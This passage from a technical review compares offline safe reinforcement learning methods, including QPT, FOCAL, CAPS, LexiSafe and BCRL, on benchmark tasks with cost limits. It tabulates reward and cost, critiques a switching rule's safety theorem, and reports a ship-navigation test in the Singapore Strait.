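| Both, plus choosing among 50 actions | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The cost term alone removed most of the reward, even though the policy still imitated recorded hoppers. Choosing among proposed actions then improved both reward and cost, so lowering the cost did not require giving up all of that reward.

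QPT may be less safe than its perfect safety record suggests. For each task, Hu and colleagues report the highest-reward configuration among those that stayed within the cost limit when tested. This favours configurations that happened to land just below the limit, and QPT's normalised cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of the 38 tasks. Some of these configurations could exceed the limit in a new test. QPT also uses the smaller of two estimates for both cost and reward, which tends to make its cost estimates too low.

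#### FOCAL: one objective for each state

FOCAL avoids setting a weight between reward and violations by giving each recorded action only one objective, either more reward or fewer violations. It chooses the objective by estimating the worst violation that could still occur if the agent did its best to avoid one. It leaves out recorded actions that look unsafe in otherwise safe states, and a further term keeps the policy close to the data.

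No single action then receives conflicting gradients, but gradients from different examples can still conflict because they update the same network. FOCAL uses the larger of its two estimates of future violations, which is the cautious choice.

When the agent acts, FOCAL samples 16 actions and discards those it estimates to be unsafe. It samples closer to typical behaviour as the agent approaches danger. On CarGoal1, adjusting the variation in this way reduced normalised cost to 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed levels of variation, with almost no change in reward.

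FOCAL's training doesn't use the cost limit and aims for no violations wherever that seems possible. FOCAL had no cost on 10 of the 26 tasks. A looser limit wouldn't change its behaviour, so it would miss any extra reward available at a higher cost.

Like O3SRL, FOCAL is safe on average but not in every training run. On CarButton2, its mean normalised cost was 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.41. If all three runs had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.16 with that mean, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The same reasoning applies to CarGoal2 and to MetaDrive's hard-sparse and hard-mean tasks.

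### Do tight limits still push methods to an extreme?

The newer methods have largely eliminated extreme recklessness from their average results, but some of their policies are still overly conservative. All three methods were tested on the five velocity tasks with a cost limit of 10, so we can compare them directly. Each entry gives normalised reward, then raw cost.

| Task | O3SRL | QPT | FOCAL |
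|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.45 at 0.5 | 0.99 at 7.8 | 0.81 at 0 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.93 at 0 | 1.01 at 0.3 | 0.95 at 0 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.51 at 2.0 | 0.88 at 4.5 | 0.83 at 0 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.05 at 0 | 0.65 at 5.8 | 0.13 at 0 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.77 at 0.2 | 0.83 at 4.7 | 0.72 at 4.2 |

On SwimmerVelocity, O3SRL and FOCAL earned at most a fifth of the reward that QPT did within the same cost limit. QPT's way of selecting results may inflate its scores, but its cost there was well below 10. On HalfCheetahVelocity, all three methods earned nearly the full reference reward with almost no cost, so a tight limit doesn't necessarily make a policy overly conservative.

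The button tasks are harder to interpret. At a limit of 10, QPT had a reward of −0.15 on CarButton1 and −0.33 on CarButton2, and FOCAL had about zero on both. QPT's results are at least partly a failure to learn, because BC-Safe had higher reward and lower cost on both tasks in Hu and colleagues' own comparison. But BC-Safe's rewards were only 0.05 and −0.01, and no method in either paper had a reward above 0.05 on these tasks while staying within the limit. It is therefore unclear whether higher reward is impossible within the limit or every method has failed to find it.

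Results can also differ widely between papers at the same cost limit. FOCAL bases its estimates of future violations on an earlier method, FISOR. On DroneRun with a limit of 5, FISOR had a normalised cost of 0.55 in FOCAL's comparison and 2.52 in O3SRL's, with almost the same reward (0.30 and 0.31).

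## Can the two agents be combined into one that does better?

The newer algorithms in the previous section train a single policy on both reward and cost. In constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), Chemingui and colleagues instead train a reward agent and a cost agent, each with its own objective. The agents share most of a neural network during training, and a switching rule then chooses between them at every step of an episode. Only the switching rule uses the cost limit κ, so one round of training works for every limit.

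### One network with two heads

A policy network turns a state into an action through several layers. In the main version of CAPS, both policies share the early layers, called the body, and each has its own output layers, called a head. Training adjusts the reward head to raise reward and the cost head to lower cost, as it would for separate agents, but both objectives also adjust the body. Each head therefore works from a description of the state that both objectives have helped to form.

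On CarGoal1, this changed all four policies. Each entry gives normalised reward, then raw cost.

| Policy | Separate agents | Shared body |
|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC reward policy | 0.06 at 89 | 0.39 at 36 |
| SAC+BC cost policy | −0.10 at 0 | 0.33 at 21.5 |
| IQL reward policy | 0.34 at 26 | 0.41 at 19 |
| IQL cost policy | 0.30 at 9 | 0.36 at 15 |

With sharing, both reward policies gained reward and reduced cost. The cost policies also gained reward, but their cost rose. The SAC+BC cost head, which is meant to be the safe policy, is no longer overly conservative, but its cost of 21.5 exceeds the tightest standard limit of 20.

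The next table covers all 38 tasks. The last column counts the tasks on which the cost policy stays within the tightest standard limit.

| Version | Mean reward, reward policy | Mean reward, cost policy | Gap | Cost policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, separate | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 31 |
| IQL, shared | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 30 |
| SAC+BC, separate | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 36 |
| SAC+BC, shared | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 27 |

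With SAC+BC, the shared cost head earned more reward than the separate cost agent on 34 tasks, and on ten of those it incurred the same cost or less. On HalfCheetahVelocity, for example, it earned a reward of 0.85, compared with −0.10 for the separate agent, and neither incurred any cost. On most of the others it incurred more cost, and it exceeded the tightest limit on 11 tasks, compared with two for the separate agent.

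With IQL, the cost head earned more reward on 23 tasks, but its average reward hardly changed. The gap between the two heads narrowed mainly because the reward head earned less. About nine tenths of that drop came from MetaDrive, where the reward head's average reward fell from 0.65 to 0.40.

A narrower gap is therefore not always an improvement. On MetaDrive's easy-sparse task, each shared SAC+BC head did worse than the other on its own objective. The cost head had a reward of 0.87 at a cost of 53, and the reward head had a reward of 0.28 at a cost of 29.

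Chemingui and colleagues suggest that the shared body learns features useful for both objectives, and that sharing steadies SAC's critics. The second explanation can't apply to IQL, because its Q-functions don't depend on the policy. Sharing has only a small effect on IQL, so steadier critics probably account for much of the gain with SAC+BC. A useful test would be to pair the cost head with a head that only imitates the data. If the cost head improved just as much, the reward signal would not be the reason for the improvement.

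### Choosing an agent at every step

During an episode, CAPS keeps a running total of the cost so far, c_spent. At each step, the reward policy and the cost policy each propose an action, and the rule works as follows:

1. Keep the actions for which c_spent + Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ κ.
2. Among these, take the one with the highest Qʳ(s, a).
3. If no action passes, take the one with the lowest Qᶜ(s, a).

Suppose κ is 20, and the predicted future cost is 10 for the reward agent's action and 3 for the cost agent's. If the car has already incurred a cost of 12, the reward agent's action would bring the total to 22, so the rule blocks it and selects the cost agent's action, which would bring the total to 15. If the car has incurred only 6, the totals would be 16 and 9, so both actions are allowed and the rule selects the one with the higher estimated reward, normally the reward agent's.

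Qᶜ comes from training the cost agent, so the predicted cost of 10 estimates the cost of taking this one action and then minimising cost for the rest of the episode. It doesn't assume that the car will follow the reward agent from then on. The rule therefore allows a risky action as long as the car can still retreat afterwards.

#### What switching can gain

This makes the rule greedy. The courier from the earlier example can always wait at the depot at no cost, so one shortcut has a predicted cost of 5. With κ at 20, the rule allows four shortcuts in a row. These use up the limit, so the courier has to wait at the depot instead of making the other six deliveries. The courier earns a reward of 40 that day at a cost of 20, which is no better than choosing one of the two agents at random each morning, while the best plan without randomising earns 68.

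A third policy that always proposes the long route wouldn't help. Qʳ is calculated as if the courier will go on maximising reward with no limit, so its value for a shortcut is always 4 higher than for the long route, and the courier still starts with four shortcuts.

CAPS can include such intermediate policies, trained on Qʳ − λQᶜ for several values of λ, but they added little in practice. With two, four and eight IQL heads, the average reward over the 38 tasks was about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, and the number of safe tasks was 34, 35 and 32. With SAC+BC, more heads made a few more tasks safe (30, 32 and 33) but slightly lowered the average reward. Chemingui and colleagues prefer four heads for performance but use two for their main results, because with two they don't have to choose λ.

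Switching between the heads does better than tossing a coin to choose one before each episode when some states are more dangerous than others, unlike in the courier example, where the deliveries are identical. On BallCircle, the IQL cost head had a reward of 0.25 at a cost of 0.5, and the reward head had 0.94 at a cost of 59. At a cost limit of 15, the switched policy had a reward of 0.65 at a cost of about 8, while the coin toss would give only 0.34 at the same cost. At a limit of 30, the switched policy had 0.76 at a cost of about 23, compared with 0.52 for the coin toss. This is plausibly because the switched policy can use the reward head when the ball is well inside the safe zone and the cost head when it is near the edge.

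Switching could gain much less on CarGoal1, because the two IQL heads were already close together. At cost limits of 10, 30 and 60, the switched policy's cost was about 12, 14 and 16, and its reward stayed between 0.29 and 0.32. FOCAL, which trains on both signals, earned about twice as much reward at a lower cost.

#### Matching the limit to a discounted estimate

The rule as written compares Qᶜ with a limit on the total cost of the episode. But with γ at 0.99, Qᶜ largely ignores distant costs. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, convert the remaining limit into discounted terms, and credit earlier work on CAPS with the idea. If an episode can last H steps and t have passed, the largest predicted cost they allow is

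δ = (κ − c_spent) / (H − t) × (1 − γ^(H − t)) / (1 − γ)

The first fraction is the remaining limit divided by the number of steps left, and the second is the discounted number of steps left. With κ at 20 and 1,000 steps to go, δ is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the car has incurred no cost by the halfway point, δ rises to about 4.

This conversion also spreads the 20 units evenly over the time left, so an agent can't plan to use them all at the beginning of the episode, as the courier does.

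### What the safety theorem guarantees

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost of the switched policy. Let Vᶜ(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s at step t, and let T be the last step. The theorem says that

expected future cost ≤ max(Vᶜ(s), κ − c_spent) + (T − t)ε

At the start of an episode, the expected cost is therefore at most κ + Tε if some policy can meet the limit.

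The theorem assumes that Qᶜ is exact, meaning that it gives the true cost of taking an action and then minimising cost perfectly. According to the paper, the result extends to estimates with bounded errors. The theorem also assumes that, after any action, the values of Vᶜ in the possible next states differ by at most ε. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so ε is 0 and the policy meets the limit exactly.

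The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the bound holds from the next step onwards. The rule chooses an action whose expected cost fits within the remaining limit or, if there is none, the action with the lowest expected cost. That expected cost is an average over the possible next states, and no next state can be worse than the average by more than ε. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the bound.

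The rule can fail when costs depend on chance. Suppose a car can repeatedly take a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an unavoidable cost of 1,000 and no cost otherwise. The predicted cost of one gamble is 10, so the rule allows it at a limit of 20. If the car is lucky, c_spent is still 0, so the rule allows the next gamble too. After 100 gambles, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent and the expected cost is about 630, even though every decision passed the check. This happens because the rule counts only costs that have occurred, not risks the car has taken and survived. In this example ε is 1,000, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

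Even a small ε can matter in a long episode. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.02 adds 20 to the bound, which doubles the tightest Safety-Gymnasium limit. Chemingui and colleagues say that ε is small in most of their benchmark tasks but don't report measurements. A small ε is plausible for CarGoal1 because a car can usually stop without entering a hazard, so the lowest achievable cost is near zero in most states and hardly depends on chance.

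The assumption of an exact Qᶜ is much harder to accept. If a parked car incurs almost no cost, a perfect cost agent should too, but the shared SAC+BC cost head incurred a cost of 21.5. The theorem also places no conditions on Qʳ or the other policies, so it guarantees nothing about reward.

### How safe is the switched policy?

By DSRL's averaged score, CAPS was safe on 34 of the 38 tasks with IQL and on 30 with SAC+BC. CDT, which also accepts a new limit after training, was safe on 19 in the same comparison (21 in Liu and colleagues' results). CAPS with IQL had the highest reward of any safe method on 18 tasks, and it trained on HalfCheetahVelocity in about 24 minutes, compared with 154 for CDT.

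The number of safe tasks depends strongly on the limit:

| Limit (Safety-Gymnasium / other families) | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Much of the drop at the tightest limits comes from the cost head. With IQL, the cost head's own average cost was above the 10 / 5 limits on 16 tasks, and the switched policy exceeded the limit on all of them. Switching earlier can't be expected to help when the cost head is itself unsafe. The switched policy also exceeded the limit on four tasks where the cost head alone would have been safe.

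#### Is sharing worth its cost?

The switching rule also works with separate agents, so we can see what the shared body contributes to the final policy. Each entry gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Algorithm and family | Switching between separate agents | Switching between shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.00 at 0.38 | 0.37 at 1.02 |
| SAC+BC, Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.25 at 1.24 | 0.55 at 0.29 |
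| SAC+BC, MetaDrive | −0.04 at 0.15 | 0.31 at 0.63 |
| IQL, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 at 0.77 | 0.36 at 0.75 |
| IQL, Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.56 at 0.84 | 0.57 at 0.79 |
| IQL, MetaDrive | 0.34 at 0.48 | 0.36 at 0.51 |

Sharing had little effect on IQL but a large effect on SAC+BC. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, it more than doubled SAC+BC's reward and made all eight tasks safe, up from four. In Safety-Gymnasium, it raised the average reward from zero to 0.37, but the average cost ended just over the limit and the number of safe tasks fell from 20 to 14.

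Much of that excess cost comes from two tasks, CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, where the switched policy had normalised costs of 3.24 and 4.98. The shared cost head had raw costs of 113 and 176 on these tasks, above even the loosest limit of 80, so there was no safe policy to switch to. Without these two tasks, the family's average normalised cost would be 0.69.

Sharing reduced SAC+BC's safe results from 33 to 30 across all 38 tasks. That is a loss if safety comes first, as it does in DSRL. But many of the 33 were safe only because the agents did almost nothing useful, so the shared version is the better policy for most purposes. IQL is a better choice for meeting a strict limit, because it gains from sharing without this loss of safety.

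The IQL scores in the main results differ from those in the sharing experiment on the five velocity tasks, although both appear to describe the same two-headed version. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the reward is 0.94 in the main results and 0.40 in the sharing experiment, and on AntVelocity it is 0.95 and 0.75. When Brahmanage and Kumar reran CAPS, they got 0.94 and 0.95, which supports the main results. The discrepancy doesn't change which tasks count as safe, and the average reward for Safety-Gymnasium is 0.36 in both sets of results.

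#### When each agent has its own cost estimate

Using the cost agent's Qᶜ to judge the reward agent's actions may seem odd. Chemingui and colleagues also tried the same switching rule with separate estimates for each head. They obtained these through fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the future reward and cost of following a given policy.

The result was overly conservative. Over the 38 tasks, the average reward fell from about 0.40 to 0.31 and normalised cost fell from 0.69 to 0.48, but the number of safe tasks stayed at 34. On CarCircle in Bullet-Safety-Gym, the reward fell from 0.69 to 0.18. With fitted estimates for reward only and the original Qᶜ for cost, the average reward was about 0.39. Estimates can rank two actions by reward without being accurate, but they must be accurate to compare a cost with a fixed limit.

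They attribute the caution to errors in the fitted estimates, which often put the cost of an action above the limit. Some of the caution would probably remain even with perfect estimates, because the new estimate is the cost of following the reward head for the whole episode, while the original Qᶜ is the cost of following it for one step and then retreating. On BallCircle, following the IQL reward head for a whole episode costs 59, so an accurate estimate would block it at the start under any standard limit. Following it for one step and then retreating may cost nothing.

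### Learning safety first and reward second

Another way to combine the two objectives is to train a single policy on them in order. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts safety first and uses reward only to choose between policies that are safe enough. The paper calls this method lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

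The method builds on IQL. Its safety phase trains the network as a cost agent. In the reward phase, the same network continues training, and each recorded action has the weight

exp(βAʳ − λAᶜ)

where λ rises when the estimated cost is above κ and falls when it is below.

The reward phase needs the cost term because neural networks can lose earlier skills when their objective changes. If the weight on cost, λ, stayed at 0, the reward phase would train a reward agent that started out cautious but could become reckless with enough training. Much of the protection against recklessness therefore comes from this weight, as in the previous section's methods that adapt it, and not just from the order of the phases. In the published algorithm for a single cost, the phases alternate within each training step, so the order is less strict than the method's name suggests.

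To update λ, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's cost from a random batch of recorded data. But a plain average over such a batch reflects the behavior that produced the data, not the new policy. If the recordings were mostly unsafe, λ could keep rising after the policy had become safe.

The theory has a gap in the same place. One theorem bounds the cost of the policy produced by the safety phase, and another bounds how much reward the final policy gives up, but neither bounds the final policy's cost. The safety bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000 at the paper's γ of 0.995. The paper acknowledges that such bounds may be loose for deep networks.

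LexiSafe was safe on all 12 tasks it was tested on, which were the five velocity tasks and every Bullet-Safety-Gym task except DroneRun. Its average reward was 0.69. The comparison did not include CAPS, but in its own main results on the same tasks, CAPS averaged 0.64 with IQL and was safe on 11, and averaged 0.63 with SAC+BC and was safe on all 12. LexiSafe's advantage is modest, and it needs separate training for each limit. The 12 tasks also leave out the 16 navigation and circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where CAPS with SAC+BC had most of its failures.

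Training in order may be more useful when there are several kinds of cost. Yang and colleagues tested this on MetaDrive's easy-dense task, first with crashes ranked above speeding and then with the order reversed. Each time, training brought the top-ranked cost under its limit, then the other cost, and then raised reward while keeping both within their limits. An IQL agent trained on reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs didn't become as safe at any crash weight they tried, up to 5,000. This shows that the ordering can work, but one task isn't enough to tell how often.

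### Making the remaining limit part of the state

Brahmanage and Kumar keep the central idea of the CAPS filter but apply it during training. An action is allowed only if the agent can take it and then retreat without exceeding its cost budget. Their method, BCRL, first learns Qᶜ and Vᶜ from the cost signal alone. It then adds the remaining budget δ to the state and trains a policy to maximise reward on the expanded state.

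Training pairs each recorded action with a random budget between Qᶜ(s, a) and the highest possible cost, so the policy learns each action only with budgets that cover its estimated cost. This uses all of the recordings, because a large enough budget covers even a high-cost action. No filter checks the policy's choices when it acts, so it must have learned correctly which actions fit which budgets.

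The larger state corrects the switching rule's greediness because the reward estimate now depends on δ, so it can account for a shortcut leaving less budget for later. For the courier with a budget of 20, the exact solution earns 68, whereas the switching rule earned 40.

#### Counting risks as well as costs

In a deterministic environment, BCRL subtracts each cost from the budget as it occurs. When chance plays a part, it uses

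δ′ = Vᶜ(s′) + (δ − Qᶜ(s, a)) / γ

where s′ is the next state. The second term is what remains after paying for the expected cost of the action, whether or not that cost occurs. The first term adds enough to cover whatever cost is now unavoidable.

In the gambling example, ignoring discounting, the first gamble reduces the budget from 20 to 10 even if nothing goes wrong. The second reduces it to 0, so the car can't take a third. The expected cost is 10 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9, which is within the limit, whereas the CAPS rule allowed an expected cost of about 630. If a gamble does go wrong, the budget rises by 1,000 to cover the cost, so a single episode can go far over the limit even though the average over episodes stays within it.

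Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that takes only actions their rule allows meets the limit on expected discounted cost. Unlike the CAPS theorem, their guarantee has no extra term for randomness, but it still requires exact values of Qᶜ and Vᶜ. When outcomes are random, the rule may exclude some policies that would meet the limit. In a small grid world where they could calculate the optimum, the method matched it when movement was reliable and earned slightly less reward when it was not.

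#### Comparison with CAPS

BCRL was safe on all 38 DSRL tasks by the averaged score. In the same tests, CAPS with IQL was safe on 34. It was unsafe on CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and DroneRun, the same four tasks as in its original results.

| Family | CAPS | BCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.36 at 0.76 | 0.38 at 0.57 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.57 at 0.86 | 0.58 at 0.67 |
| MetaDrive | 0.38 at 0.54 | 0.69 at 0.81 |

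The entries give normalised reward, then normalised cost. In the first two families, BCRL's main advantage was lower cost. In MetaDrive it earned far more reward, which shows how cautious CAPS was there. On the easy-mean task, CAPS earned a reward of 0.02 at a cost of 0.21, while BCRL earned 0.73 at 0.94. CAPS left most of the cost limit unused and was clearly overly conservative. The reward agent doesn't explain the low reward, since it earned 0.70 on its own. When Chemingui and colleagues switched between separate agents on this task, the policy earned only 0.01.

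The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the budget to the state, because the way BCRL and CAPS train their cost estimates may also differ. BCRL uses an expectile of 0.2 to 0.4, which favours lower-cost actions, as the theory requires. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether CAPS favours lower-cost or higher-cost actions.

BCRL can still become too reckless or too conservative if its settings are wrong. On DroneRun, raising the cost expectile from 0.2 to 0.4 cut reward from 0.58 to −0.01 and normalised cost from 0.54 to 0. On BallRun, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.09. Brahmanage and Kumar chose the settings for each family by experiment, so a user with only offline data might not find settings that work.

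Like CAPS, the method depends on the quality of its cost estimate. Stopping the estimate's training after a fifth of the usual steps raised normalised cost from 0.50 to 2.79 on CarCircle1 and from 0.53 to 2.49 on CarCircle2. The paper describes the overall effect as minor, which is fair for CarGoal1 and HalfCheetahVelocity but not for the two CarCircle tasks.

The last test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. A simulated ship had to reach its goal among other ships that replayed their recorded routes, and it incurred a cost whenever it came within 555 metres of one. The tests used the most crowded fifth of the situations.

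| | Reached the goal | Time steps too close to another ship | Average distance from the captain's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 100% | 30% | 0 m |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% | 87 m |
| BCRL | 88% | 26% | 52 m |

Both methods kept further away from other ships than the captains did, but reached the goal less often. BCRL reached it more often than CAPS but spent slightly more time too close to other ships, so neither is better on both measures. The differences in time spent too close are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 5 percentage points for CAPS and 3 for BCRL.
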